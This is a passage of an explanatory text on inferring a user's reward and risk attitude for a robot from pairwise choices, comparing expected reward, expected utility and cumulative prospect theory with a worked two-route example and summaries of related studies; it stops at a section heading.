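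An engineer might save time by describing the certain route in words and showing clips only of the risky one. Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025), in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices Between a Described and an Experienced Option?*, tested this kind of mixture with money gambles. In their first experiment, 219 students each made 112 choices, with both gambles described, both sampled, or one of each. They then ran a preregistered replication online. People's value and weighting functions differed clearly between the all-described and all-sampled conditions. In the mixed condition, people evaluated both gambles in the same way and didn't favour either format. So mixing the formats doesn't seem to bias the choice towards one route, but parameters fitted to one kind of display may not carry over to another.

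### How wording and defaults set the reference point

The display can also influence what a user regards as normal. "98% of trips arrive" and "2% of trips collide" describe the same route. If she reads that 98% of trips arrive, she may compare each trip with a collision and see any safe trip as a gain. If she reads that 2% collide, she may take a quick, uneventful trip as normal and see even the slow trip as a loss. A default can have a similar effect. If the settings screen preselects the longer route, she may come to regard the slow trip as normal.

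With the standard parameters, CPT gives these values:

| What she regards as normal | Reference point | Route A | Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A collision | −100 | 54.5 | 60.1 | B |
| A reward of zero | 0 | −1.5 | 4.1 | B |
| The slow trip | +5 | −4.8 | 0 | B |
| The quick trip | +10 | −8.8 | −9.3 | A |

She takes the hallway only when her reference point is the quick trip. If "2% of trips collide" sets that reference point, CPT predicts that mentioning collisions will make her take more risk. One might expect the opposite, since 98% success sounds reassuring and 2% collisions sounds alarming. CPT can't resolve this disagreement, so the engineer has to test the wordings by showing each to half of the users. Stating both figures avoids stressing one side, but it doesn't determine the reference point either.

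A user may also judge a robot against the one she has now. If her present robot collides on 5% of its trips, she may see a 2% collision rate as an improvement. Standard CPT can't represent this directly, because its reference point is a level of outcome and 5% is a rate. The engineer could instead use the present robot's average reward, which is 4.5 if its other trips are quick. With that reference point, CPT still predicts that the user will choose the long way round, and the calculation doesn't include the improvement in safety.

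### Judging the result or the decision

When each option is a single clip, the user may judge the result or the decision. Knox and colleagues compared a model for each: summed reward, which they call partial return, and regret, which they calculate as

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here V* is the robot's average total reward from its current situation s if it acts as well as possible. Q* is the average if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. For the two routes, V* is 7.8, the average for the hallway, so choosing the long way lowers the average reward by 2.8.

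| Clip | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| A, quick arrival | 10 | 0 |
| A, collision | −100 | 0 |
| B, slow arrival | 5 | 2.8 |

With β = 1, the regret model predicts that the user will prefer the hallway clip to the slow one 94% of the time, even if the hallway clip ends in a collision. But she can judge the decision separately from its outcome only if she knows collisions are rare, so the display still has to show the odds of a collision.

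Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited preferences based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. They also found that regret predicted people's answers better than partial return in a simulated delivery game. Since that game had no randomness, regret differed from partial return only by accounting for the situations where a clip started and ended. In their example, a clip of a car speeding towards a wall ends just before the crash. It has a higher partial return than a clip in which the car escapes with a scrape, but a person would probably prefer the escape. The delivery game result is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip, but it doesn't show whether they would excuse an unlucky collision.

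Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to influence whether people judge clips by partial return or by regret. They taught participants the rewards in a similar delivery game so that the researchers could check how well each model predicted the answers. In one experiment, with about 40 people per group, they displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, and people's answers moved towards whichever quantity they saw. Training people to calculate one of the quantities also worked, with 10 people per group. When participants moved to a different game, the partial return training still had an effect but the regret training didn't, possibly because it had tired them.

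Changing only the question had smaller effects. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted answers significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could have a bad result. Asking about decision-making still had no significant effect on how well regret predicted the answers. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly shifted people's answers towards regret, although it was meant to make them consider the rewards in the clip and the vehicle's final position. Each group had only ten people, but the result is a good reason to test a question before relying on it.

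Showing users the quantity the model calculates had a clear effect, but it would spoil a study of risk attitudes. If the screen shows that route A averages 7.8 and route B averages 5, more users will probably choose A, and expected reward will then fit their answers better. An engineer who has already decided that the robot should maximise expected reward might want this, but she would learn very little about how users weigh a 2% risk when they aren't shown the averages.

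### A query for the two routes

For the route example, the user could first watch one clip each of a quick arrival, a collision and a slow arrival. The screen should explain that these clips show what can happen, and that they don't show how often. It then describes both routes in the same format, with a grid of 100 figures for each:

- Route A: of 100 trips, 98 arrive quickly and 2 end in a collision.
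- Route B: of 100 trips, all 100 arrive slowly.

The question is "Which route should the robot take on its next trip?" It specifies one trip because a user might answer differently about a permanent rule, since the chance of at least one collision in 100 trips is 87%. The screen shows no averages, and neither route is preselected. The software randomises which route appears on the left. It also repeats the question with other collision probabilities, such as 0.5% and 10%, to separate overweighting from a strong dislike of collisions. All the grids need to be the same size, so if 0.5% is included, every count should be out of 200.

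At the end, the software asks the user how many of those trips she thought would end in a collision. If she remembers the 2% chance as 6%, a mistaken belief may explain her choices. If she remembers it correctly but chooses as if it were 6%, probability weighting is a better explanation, as long as it also fits her answers at the other probabilities.

A second group of users should learn about route A from fifty shuffled clips, exactly one of which shows a collision. If the readers give the collision a weight of 6% and the viewers give it 2%, the engineer can't treat either weight as a fixed trait of her users. She should use the weight from the display that is closest to how people will learn about the robot in practice.

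Other comparisons can reveal specific effects of the display. If viewers who saw the collision near the end avoid the hallway more than those who saw it near the beginning, the order of the clips is affecting their answers. If people shown only "98 arrive" choose differently from people shown only "2 collide", the wording is affecting their choices, perhaps by changing the reference point. Showing the same collision rate on a larger grid shouldn't affect the choice. If users become more cautious when 2 collisions in 100 trips become 4 in 200, a model fitted to their answers will include their reaction to the larger number in its estimate of their attitude to risk.

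## How to learn a reward and a risk attitude from the same choices

An engineer wants to use the answers about the two routes to estimate how bad each user considers a collision and how heavily that user weighs a 2% chance of one. Both estimates come from the same answers, so an error in one leads to an error in the other. If the engineer assumes the wrong risk attitude, the model can fit a user's answers perfectly and still produce the wrong reward.

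### Fitting the two models

The engineer chooses a value model, puts it into the Bradley-Terry formula, and searches for the parameters that make the recorded answers most probable. Tung and colleagues do this for both expected reward and CPT. They describe each outcome o by a list of features φ(o), and its reward is the weighted sum θ·φ(o), where θ contains the reward weights. Under expected reward, the value of a behaviour is

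$$V(A) = \sum_i p_i\,\theta\cdot\phi(o_i)$$

Under CPT, with reference point r, value function v and decision weights π, it is

$$V(A) = \sum_i \pi_i\,v(\theta\cdot\phi(o_i) - r)$$

In both cases the search minimises

$$-\sum_k \ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(V(\text{chosen}_k) - V(\text{rejected}_k))}}$$

Each answer k adds a penalty, which is about 0.1 if the model gave the user's actual choice a probability of 90% and about 2.3 if that probability was 10%.

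Expected reward is easy to fit because the value of a behaviour depends only on its average features. This makes the problem an ordinary logistic regression, and a standard solver will find the best weights. Doubling θ and halving β gives the same predictions, so the engineer has to fix one of them, for example by setting β to 1.

CPT adds the two exponents of the value function (α for gains and η for losses, since β denotes the noise), loss aversion λ, the weighting parameters γ and δ, and possibly r. The search is harder because θ determines which outcome ranks worst, so the decision weights change as θ changes. The value function is also infinitely steep at the reference point when its exponents are below 1, which can cause problems for gradient-based methods. It helps to start from several points, including the expected-reward solution, because CPT reduces to expected reward when α, η,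 λ, γ and δ all equal 1.

### How a risk attitude becomes a false reward

Suppose a user values a quick arrival at +10 and a collision at −100, and chooses exactly as CPT predicts with the standard parameters. The engineer varies the certain reward of route B until the user is indifferent between the routes, which happens at about −0.6. Software that assumes the user maximizes expected reward then solves 0.98 × 10 + 0.02c = −0.6 for the value of a collision, c, and gets about −521.

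With −521 in place of −100, the software predicts the same point of indifference as the user's own. More questions about a 2% risk won't reveal the mistake, but questions about other risks will:

| Chance of a collision | Sure reward she finds equally good | Value of a collision implied by expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +4.7 | −1,053 |
| 2% | −0.6 | −521 |
| 10% | −9.7 | −187 |
| 50% | −38 | −87 |
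| 90% | −74 | −83 |

Suppose the robot has learned a value of −521 for a collision from questions about 2% risks, and it comes to a corridor with a 50% chance of a collision. It values the corridor at about −255 and would accept any smaller certain loss to avoid it. The user would accept a certain loss of at most 38. If the software had used the correct collision value of −100 and ignored her probability weighting, it would have valued the corridor at −45, much closer to her own valuation.

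For risks below 2%, the robot isn't cautious enough. At 0.5%, it values the hallway at 7.3 and prefers it to the long way round, which is worth 5, but the user values the hallway at only 4.7 and prefers the long way. Errors in this direction matter more in practice, because a well-designed robot should mostly face small risks.

Assuming CPT can cause the opposite error. If a user weighs probabilities correctly and values a collision at −521, an engineer who fixes the CPT parameters at their standard values would conclude from the same indifference at −0.6 that the user values a collision at −100. In the 50% corridor, the robot would then gamble on a collision to avoid a certain loss of 40, although the user would have accepted a loss of up to 255. Taking the parameters from the literature and fitting only the reward is therefore risky.

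### A test with simulated users

Tung and colleagues tested joint estimation in their simulated navigation task. They set the true reward weights at 0.10 for clearance, −0.20 for making pedestrians deviate, 0.30 for progress, 0.05 for smoothness and −0.25 for each collision. Simulated users then compared pairs of the robot's seven actions, with each action represented by its 50 simulated runs. One kind of user followed expected reward. The other two followed CPT, one with the standard parameters (the "T&K" profile) and one with a "Strong" profile, which set both exponents to 0.80, λ to 3 and both weighting parameters to 0.50.

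They trained two learners on the answers, one that assumed expected reward and one that estimated the reward weights and the CPT parameters together. They scored each learner on scenes kept out of training, using action regret, which is how much worse the learner's chosen action is than the one the simulated user would choose. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds and plotted regret against the number of comparisons.

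Each learner had lower regret than the other with users who matched its model. The paper attributes the CPT learner's higher regret with expected-reward users to its unnecessary extra parameters. With both kinds of CPT user, the CPT learner's regret fell steadily as the number of comparisons grew, while the other learner's stayed higher.

This shows that the joint fit can work when its assumptions hold. Whether they hold for people remains untested, because the users were simulated and the CPT learner used the same form of model as the CPT users. The other learner assumed linear utility, so CPT wasn't compared with expected utility using a curved utility function.

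By the paper's definition, regret also seems to be calculated using the simulated user's values for both actions, so it can penalize a learner for having a different risk attitude. In the route example, a learner that knew every reward but used the true probabilities would choose the hallway. A CPT user would choose the long way, so the learner would have a regret of 5.6 despite its perfect reward function. Lower regret may therefore mean that the CPT learner recovered the reward weights better, or only that it copied the user's risk attitude. Comparing the estimated weights with the true ones would show which.

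The T&K profile also distorts small risks more than Tversky and Kahneman's own model does. They estimated 0.61 and 0.69 for their own weighting function, but Tung and colleagues put these numbers into Prelec's. With 0.69, Prelec's function gives a 2% chance of loss a weight of 7.7%, while Tversky and Kahneman's gives it 6.2%. The Strong profile gives it 13.8%. The smallest nonzero risk in the experiment is 2%, because every action has 50 equally likely runs.

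### How bad is the wrong model?

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight different departures from perfect rationality, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism. A robot watched each simulated person act in small random environments and updated its beliefs about 64 possible reward functions. When the robot wrongly treated a biased person as noisy-rational, its beliefs could end up worse than they started. When it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, it still often did much better than with the noisy-rational model.

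That result is encouraging for an engineer whose CPT parameters are only roughly right, but the study didn't test CPT. Its closest bias, which Chan and colleagues call "Prospect Bias", makes people loss-averse and less sensitive to large amounts, but it leaves out the probability weighting that reversed the choice in the route example.

They also found that a bias can make people easier to learn from if the robot's model of them includes that bias. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently depending on their reward, while those who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost identically under all four, so their driving revealed almost nothing about their reward. In the random environments, Prospect Bias was the only one of the eight biases that never helped reward learning.

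Probability weighting might help where Prospect Bias didn't. If the value of a collision falls from −100 to −120, an expected-reward user's sure equivalent for route A falls by 0.4. A user with the standard CPT parameters gives the collision more weight, so her sure equivalent falls by 0.7. We can therefore learn more from her answers about small risks about how bad she considers a collision, but only if we know her weighting function.

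### What each parameter needs from the data

| Parameter | Choices that help to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Reward weights θ | Certain outcomes that trade one feature against another |
| Exponents α and η | Gains of several sizes, and losses of several sizes |
| Loss aversion λ | Options that combine gains with losses |
| Weighting parameters γ and δ | Gains and losses, each at several probabilities |
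| Reference point r | The same gamble with every reward raised or lowered |
| Noise β | The same question repeated |

If every question involves a 2% chance of a collision, the answers depend only on the product of the collision's decision weight, λ, and the size of the loss raised to the power η. With the other parameters unchanged and λ at 2.25, a weight of 6.2% and a collision at −100 give the same product as a weight of 2% and a collision at −364. A weight of 2%, no loss aversion (λ = 1) and a collision at −915 also give that product. The fitting software will still return a single set of estimates, which may depend on where the search started.

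Loss aversion is easy to misestimate for a similar reason. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, learn the value functions for gains and losses separately. To join them, they also need the ratio of the largest gain's value to the largest loss's value. When the two amounts are equal, this ratio reflects loss aversion. With the standard parameters it is 1/2.25, or about 0.44. Questions that involve only gains or only losses can't determine the ratio directly.

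The Bradley-Terry formula can hide this gap in the data. In a question about losses alone, doubling λ has the same effect as doubling β, since both make the answers more consistent. If the software uses one β for all questions, it will estimate λ from how much more consistent people are about losses than about gains. A user who pays more attention when the screen mentions collisions will then look loss-averse.

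Risk attitudes are hard to identify even without CPT's extra parameters. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) assume that people maximise expected utility, that the reward is known, and that only the shape of the utility function is unknown. They prove that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour in one environment can be insufficient, because two utility functions can both explain that behaviour yet share no optimal course of action once the probabilities change. Observing the person's optimal behaviour under every possible set of probabilities and rewards would identify the utility function uniquely. An engineer will have much less data than that, but the result is a good reason to vary both the probabilities and the rewards.

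The reward someone has already collected may also affect their choices. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do at each point of a five-step task with monetary rewards. Ten gave different answers for the same situation depending on how much they had earned so far. If robot users are similar, an engineer should record what happened earlier in a trip before assuming that the reference point is always zero.

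### Questions that separate the explanations

Expected utility can fit the table of sure equivalents above, although expected reward can't. If a quick arrival has utility 1 and a collision has utility 0, the fit is exact in every row when the sure equivalents +4.7, −0.6, −9.7, −38 and −74 have utilities 0.995, 0.98, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Utilities can be chosen this way for any such table, as long as it uses only two risky outcomes and the sure equivalent gets worse as the risk grows.

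To test expected utility itself, the engineer can go back to the lift that is broken half the time. When it is broken, the robot gets a reward of 0 on either route. Under expected utility, these breakdowns can't change the collision risk at which the user switches routes. Under CPT with the standard parameters, they lower that risk from about 0.45% to about 0.30%, counting only the trips on which the lift works.

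The screen should state the overall chance of each outcome, because a user who reads the lift's reliability separately may ignore it. At a risk of 0.375% and with β = 1, she would choose the hallway about 60% of the time when the lift always works and 44% when it works half the time. The test would need about 160 answers to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

In *Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects*, Hines and Larson (2010) describe a larger effect of the same kind from Kahneman and Tversky's work. Most people prefer a certain 3,000 dollars to an 80% chance of 4,000, but they tend to prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. No utility function can produce both choices.

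Another approach is to learn the reward from questions without risk. Lazzati and Metelli proved that a person's utility curve has no effect on her best behaviour when outcomes are certain. The same applies to CPT's value function, since more reward always has a higher value. The engineer could therefore ask how long a delay would be as bad as a certain collision. If each second of delay subtracts half a point and the user says 200 seconds, a collision is worth −100. The engineer then has only her risk attitude left to learn from her answers about a 2% risk.

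This is easy to try, though some users will refuse to accept a collision however much delay it avoids, and others may not believe that a collision is guaranteed. It also assumes that the user adds up all the features before comparing the total with a reference point. If she judges delays and collisions against separate reference points, loss aversion could affect her answer even without risk.

The engineer can also look for questions to which the remaining explanations predict different answers. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) starts from a finite list of possible risk attitudes and shows that there are environments in which any two of them lead to different choices. The CPT user who values a collision at −100 and the expected-reward user who values it at −521 give the same answers about 2% risks. But given a choice between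 a certain loss of 60 and a 50% chance of a collision, the CPT user gambles and the expected-reward user accepts the loss. With β = 1, a single answer is almost enough to tell them apart.

The most informative questions often involve the most alarming risks. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which recovers risk parameters from observed behaviour, warns that people may opt out if the software steers them into very risky situations. Hypothetical questions avoid exposing people to those risks, but people might not act the way they answer.

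### Letting the software choose the next question

Hines and Larson studied what happens when software that asks users questions assumes expected utility but the user follows CPT. The software uses standard gambles, as in the earlier slow trip example. If the user finds a certain outcome exactly as good as a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst, the software sets that outcome's utility to 0.9. But a CPT user gives the 90% chance a weight of only 0.71, for gains and with the standard parameters.

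They simulated such a user choosing between two gambles for money. After each answer, the software narrowed the range of possible utilities. It stopped once it calculated that its recommendation could be at most 0.01 worse than the best option, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The true shortfall exceeded this limit in 31.5% of cases, and exceeded it by more than 0.15 in 4%.

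Their solution is to ask questions in which the probability weighting cancels out. The software first finds the probability p* at which

$$\frac{w(p^*)}{w(1-p^*)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Someone who weights probabilities correctly has a p* of 1/3, while with the standard parameters for gains it is 24.3%. The software then asks which reward v would make her indifferent between a p* chance of a reward t and a 1 − p* chance of v, with the same smaller reward s otherwise. Under CPT, her answer must lie exactly halfway between s and t in value:

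$$u(v) = \frac{u(s) + u(t)}{2}$$

For example, with s = 0 and t = 10, the standard CPT user would answer about 4.5. The software would correctly conclude that, to her, a reward of 4.5 is worth half as much as 10. If it had assumed expected utility, it would have concluded that 4.5 is worth only 32% as much as 10.

Finding p* took an average of 14 questions in Hines and Larson's simulations. They then allowed up to 20 questions about outcomes, and by the fifth the recommendation was typically only about 0.01 worse than the best one. The simulated users never made mistakes, and Hines and Larson acknowledge that real people may not be able to answer such questions accurately enough. Losses need their own p*, which is 26.8% with the standard parameters. The method also doesn't measure how she weights a 2% chance, so the engineer needs further questions to predict her choices about rare collisions.

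Zhang and colleagues learn the value and weighting functions together. They assume only the general shapes that cumulative prospect theory describes, and they approximate each curve with straight segments. Each answer rules out some of the possible curves, and an optimiser selects the next question to rule out as many of the rest as possible. The software first learns about gains and losses separately, then uses the resulting weights to design questions that join the two halves of the value function. This produces a set of curves that fit the answers, and the software can plan for the worst of them without having to pick one. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for financial losses and tested it on simulated preferences.

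Users who haven't been told the odds need a different model. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) assume that a person considers a range of probabilities possible and prepares for the worst of them. If she values a collision at −100 and thinks its chance could be nearly 10%, route A is worth about −0.6 to her, the same as to the CPT user. Their software narrows the range by creating situations that test probabilities her earlier choices haven't ruled out. It has to know in advance how bad each outcome is, so it doesn't learn the reward and the risk attitude together.

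### Pooling answers from several people

One user will rarely answer enough questions to estimate all these parameters. Researchers can instead fit a single model to everyone's answers, and Hines and Larson report that fitting specific CPT formulas had worked better for groups than for individuals. But a pooled model may not describe any individual user.

Suppose half of the users value a collision at −100, the other half value it at −900, and all of them weigh probabilities correctly. The first half accept the hallway when the risk is below 4.5%, and the second half when it is below 0.55%. At any risk between those two, about half of the users choose the hallway. Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% changes nobody's choice, so the pooled data look like the choices of one person who barely notices differences between small probabilities. A CPT model could fit these data with a flat weighting function,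 even though none of the users distort probabilities.

A hierarchical model is usually a better compromise. It gives each user her own parameters but assumes they come from a shared distribution, which it estimates from everyone's answers. A user who has answered three questions gets estimates close to the group average, while one who has answered 200 gets estimates that mostly reflect her own choices. In the example above, the engineer would also need to let the distribution have two peaks, or the software would pull the estimates for both kinds of user towards a value that fits neither.

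### What choices alone can't settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general limit in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into actions. If we assume nothing about the planner, the person's behaviour is compatible with every reward function. A user who always avoids collisions might dislike them, or she might love them and always choose the opposite of what she wants.

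Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the perverse explanation only reverses the reward and the planner, so it is about as simple as the sensible one. A planner that ignores rewards and repeats the observed behaviour is likely to be simpler than either. Observing her in more environments helps in Lazzati and Metelli's case, where the software can assume that she maximises expected utility, but it doesn't help here.

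In practice, expected utility and CPT both assume that people prefer better outcomes, which rules out the perverse explanations. An engineer using either model can therefore learn most of what they need by asking enough varied questions. But no question about the routes can show whether a user who treats a 2% chance of a collision as if it were 6.2% has misjudged the risk or really cares that much about rare accidents.

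The engineer could ask her which explanation is right, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such judgements are unstable. They cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's counterexample to expected utility. People disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

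## How to tell which model predicts better, and what choices between gambles show

An engineer can fit expected reward, expected utility and CPT to a user's answers, then check which model best predicts answers not used for fitting. CPT includes expected reward as a special case, so it should fit the original answers at least as well, and only new answers give a fair comparison. In the largest such comparison on money gambles, prospect theory beat expected utility by only about one percentage point. The difference is much larger on a few carefully chosen questions.

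### Rules for a fair test

The test should compare all three models, with expected utility's curve fitted to the data. Suppose a user faces the earlier choice between 100 dollars for certain and an 80% chance of 130 dollars 100 times, and takes the certain 100 dollars 80 times. The gamble has the higher average, so expected reward can't give the certain option more than a 50% chance. Its best fit is therefore 50% for each option, with a penalty of 0.69 per answer. CPT can match the 80% exactly, which lowers the penalty to 0.50 per answer, or by about 19 points in total. But expected utility with a square-root curve can match it too, so CPT's better fit than expected reward isn't evidence against expected utility.

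All three models should also include the same allowance for careless answers. If attentive users choose the long way round 90% of the time and a fifth of users click at random, the overall rate falls to 82%, and the group looks more willing to take risks than it is. According to the meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), most risk-taking tasks make random choices look like risk seeking. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, estimate that ignoring decision errors on one common but fairly complex type of task biases the median person's measured risk aversion by 50%.

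The engineer should fit the models to each user's answers separately, or use a hierarchical model if users give few answers. She should then test the models on questions she didn't use for fitting, because a flexible model can score well on a repeated question by reproducing the user's earlier answer. For the two routes, she could fit the models to collision risks of 0.5%, 2% and 10%, then test them at 1%, 5% and 50%. This is also closer to the intended use, because the robot will face risks that the questions didn't cover.

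Testing on new questions already penalises unnecessary parameters, since parameters that fit noise predict badly. If there are too few answers to hold any back, a formula can penalise extra parameters instead. The Akaike information criterion subtracts one unit of log-likelihood per parameter, and the Bayesian information criterion subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of answers. With 100 answers, a CPT model with five more parameters than its rival has to improve the log-likelihood by more than 5 under the first criterion and by more than 11.5 under the second. In the 100-dollar example, CPT improves on expected reward by 19, which is enough under both criteria, but it does not improve on expected utility, so neither criterion favours it over that model.

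The test also needs questions on which the models disagree. Suppose two models disagree on 5% of the questions, and on those one predicts 80% of answers correctly and the other 20%. Their overall accuracy differs by only 3 percentage points, which is easy to dismiss. It's better to choose those questions before seeing any answers and report the score on them separately.

Repeating questions lets us estimate the highest accuracy any model could reach. A user who gives the same answer to a repeated question 82% of the time is probably choosing her preferred option about 90% of the time, so even a model that always identified her preferred option would mispredict about one answer in ten.

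A test can follow several of these rules and still be hard to interpret. In *A Subjective Model of Human Decision Making Based on Quantum Decision Theory*, Zhang and Kjellström (2021) used an existing dataset in which people chose between a sure number of points and a gamble with the same average. Their model adds an "attraction" term to the ordinary value of each option. They fitted it to each participant separately and tested it on a sixth of that person's trials at a time. In the first of their two datasets, with 19 participants, accuracy rose from 75.7% without the attraction term to 81.2% when the term included the wording, the time limit, the result of the previous gamble and the points the person still needed.

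Zhang and Kjellström report that this model also beat CPT. However, participants saw the same games repeatedly, and the random split put copies of a game in both the training and test sets. The model's new terms also used information that ordinary CPT ignores. I therefore take the result as evidence that wording and time pressure affect choices, not as evidence for the quantum formula. CPT could include these effects through a changing reference point. The dataset can't test expected reward, because the options in every ordinary trial have equal average rewards and the expected-reward model therefore predicts a coin flip.

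### A pattern that no utility curve fits

Kahneman and Tversky's gambles for 3,000 and 4,000 dollars separate expected utility from CPT whatever the shape of the utility curve. If u(0) = 0, preferring a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 means that

$$u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000)$$

Preferring a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000 means that

$$0.2\,u(4000) > 0.25\,u(3000)$$

Multiplying the second line by 4 gives 0.8 u(4000) > u(3000), which contradicts the first line. Economists call this pattern of choices the common-ratio effect, because both chances in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first.

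CPT can explain it. With the standard parameters, going from certainty to an 80% chance cuts the decision weight by 39%, while going from 25% to 20% cuts it by only 10%. The value of 4,000 is 29% higher than that of 3,000, which is too little to make up for the first cut but more than enough for the second.

Allais's counterexample instead removes a chance that both options share. The first choice is between a million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. Under expected utility, the 89% chance of a million cancels out of the first choice, so both choices depend on whether 0.11 u(1m) is greater than 0.10 u(5m).

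CPT allows Allais's pattern, but the standard parameters don't produce it. With them, the gamble in the first choice has about 1.5 times the value of the certain million, because the value function is nearly straight and five million is a much larger prize. Producing the pattern with the same weighting function would require lowering the exponent α from 0.88 to below about 0.24, so the standard parameters evidently don't extend to stakes of millions.

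Noise makes these patterns harder to interpret. Under expected utility, dividing both chances by four also divides the difference in value between the options by four, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts choices closer to 50%. For example, a user who takes the safer option 80% of the time in the first choice would take it only 59% of the time in the second.

Differences between users can even reverse which option the majority takes. Suppose 60% of users prefer the safer option and take it 88% of the time in the first choice and 62% in the second. The other 40% strongly prefer the riskier option. They almost never take the safer one in the first choice and take it 5% of the time in the second. The overall share taking the safer option falls from 53% to 39%, although every user follows expected utility with some noise.

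This explanation has limits. If 80% of people take the certain 3,000, as in Kahneman and Tversky's study, then at least 56% should take the safer option in the second choice, however much users differ. But most people in the study took the riskier one, which is strong evidence against expected utility with this kind of noise. If the swing between the two choices were smaller, researchers would need to record which person gave which answers.

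In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to another apparent inconsistency. People often seem more risk-averse when they choose between two options than when they say what each is worth. Across two collections of 323 and 424 experiments, about 70–80% show this difference. But under their strongest assumptions about noise and differences between people, 80–90% of the experiments are statistically consistent with stable preferences.

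O'Donoghue and colleagues' second collection includes both kinds of answer from the same people, which allows a more powerful test. Assuming that preferences and noise follow normal distributions, they reject stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The differences between choices and valuations have no consistent direction overall, but when one option is certain and the other has two outcomes, as with the two routes, choices tend to show more risk aversion. An engineer who fits CPT to sure equivalents and tests it on choices could therefore reject it even if it would have predicted each kind of answer well when fitted to that kind alone.

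### What the large tests found

In 2020, researchers in 19 countries put 17 of the questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study to 4,098 people, adjusting only the sums of money. In the pooled data, 94% of the original results replicated, as did 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions, which include the common-ratio effect. Most effects were smaller than in 1979. The weakest evidence was for the reflection effect, in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain but seek it when they stand to lose. In the one comparison that failed, people split about evenly on both questions, so there was no preference to reverse.

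In these comparisons, prospect theory could account for 91% of people's choices and expected utility for 44%. Prospect theory has an advantage because it rules out less. Two questions have four possible pairs of answers. Expected utility typically allows two of these pairs and prospect theory allows three, so random clicking would agree with expected utility about 50% of the time and with prospect theory about 75%. Even so, prospect theory did better than random clicking would predict, while expected utility did worse. However, Kahneman and Tversky had chosen the questions to expose failures of expected utility, so these percentages don't show how often it fails on ordinary choices.

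People also differ in ways that the average result doesn't show. The researchers counted how often each person's choices fitted prospect theory but contradicted expected utility, and the most common count was five. An engineer can't assume that a particular user has every distortion in the theory just because most people in a large group show each one.

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) tested the theories on people's decisions about 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest previous dataset. Each participant's payment depended on one of their choices, selected at random. The researchers used neural networks to learn the best curves for each theory, instead of choosing formulas for the utility curve and weighting function in advance. They trained the networks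 on about 9,000 pairs and tested them on about 1,000 others, averaging the results over 50 runs.

| Model | Pairs on which it predicts the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned utility curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned value and weighting curves | 82.33% |
| Mixture of two utility and two weighting curves | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted network that sees both gambles | 84.81% |

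The unrestricted network gives a rough upper limit on how well a model can predict these choices. It beats expected utility by 3.4 percentage points, and adding probability weighting gains 0.9 of those points, about a quarter. Most of the remaining gain comes from letting the value of a gamble depend on the gamble it is compared with, which neither expected utility nor CPT allows. For example, people may judge the hallway differently when the other route is slow than when it is also dangerous.

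The learned weighting function still overweighted events of low to medium probability, but much less than in typical applications of prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues attribute part of the difference to their wider range of gambles. Even a small distortion could change the choice between the two routes. With the standard value function, the long way round has the higher CPT value if the user gives the 2% chance of a collision a weight of 2.6% and the 98% chance of a quick arrival a weight of 97.3%.

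The mixture model helps explain the smaller average distortion. It has two weighting functions, a straight line and one that overweights small probabilities, and two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses symmetrically and one that is loss-averse. It blends the two functions of each kind differently for each pair of gambles. The blend of weighting functions depends mostly on the worst outcome and the number of losses, so how a user weights a 2% risk of a bump may be a poor guide to how she weights a 2% risk of a collision.

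With amounts of data similar to earlier experiments, CPT predicted better than the version of prospect theory that weights each outcome separately, but with the full dataset it did slightly worse. The learned curves needed a fifth to a quarter of the full dataset before they beat the best standard formulas. CPT with a simple formula is therefore still a sensible choice for an engineer with 100 answers from one user. When Peterson and colleagues adapted their models to individual participants, the mixture had only a slightly lower squared error than prospect theory, at 0.058 against 0.063.

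### Where CPT's predictions fail

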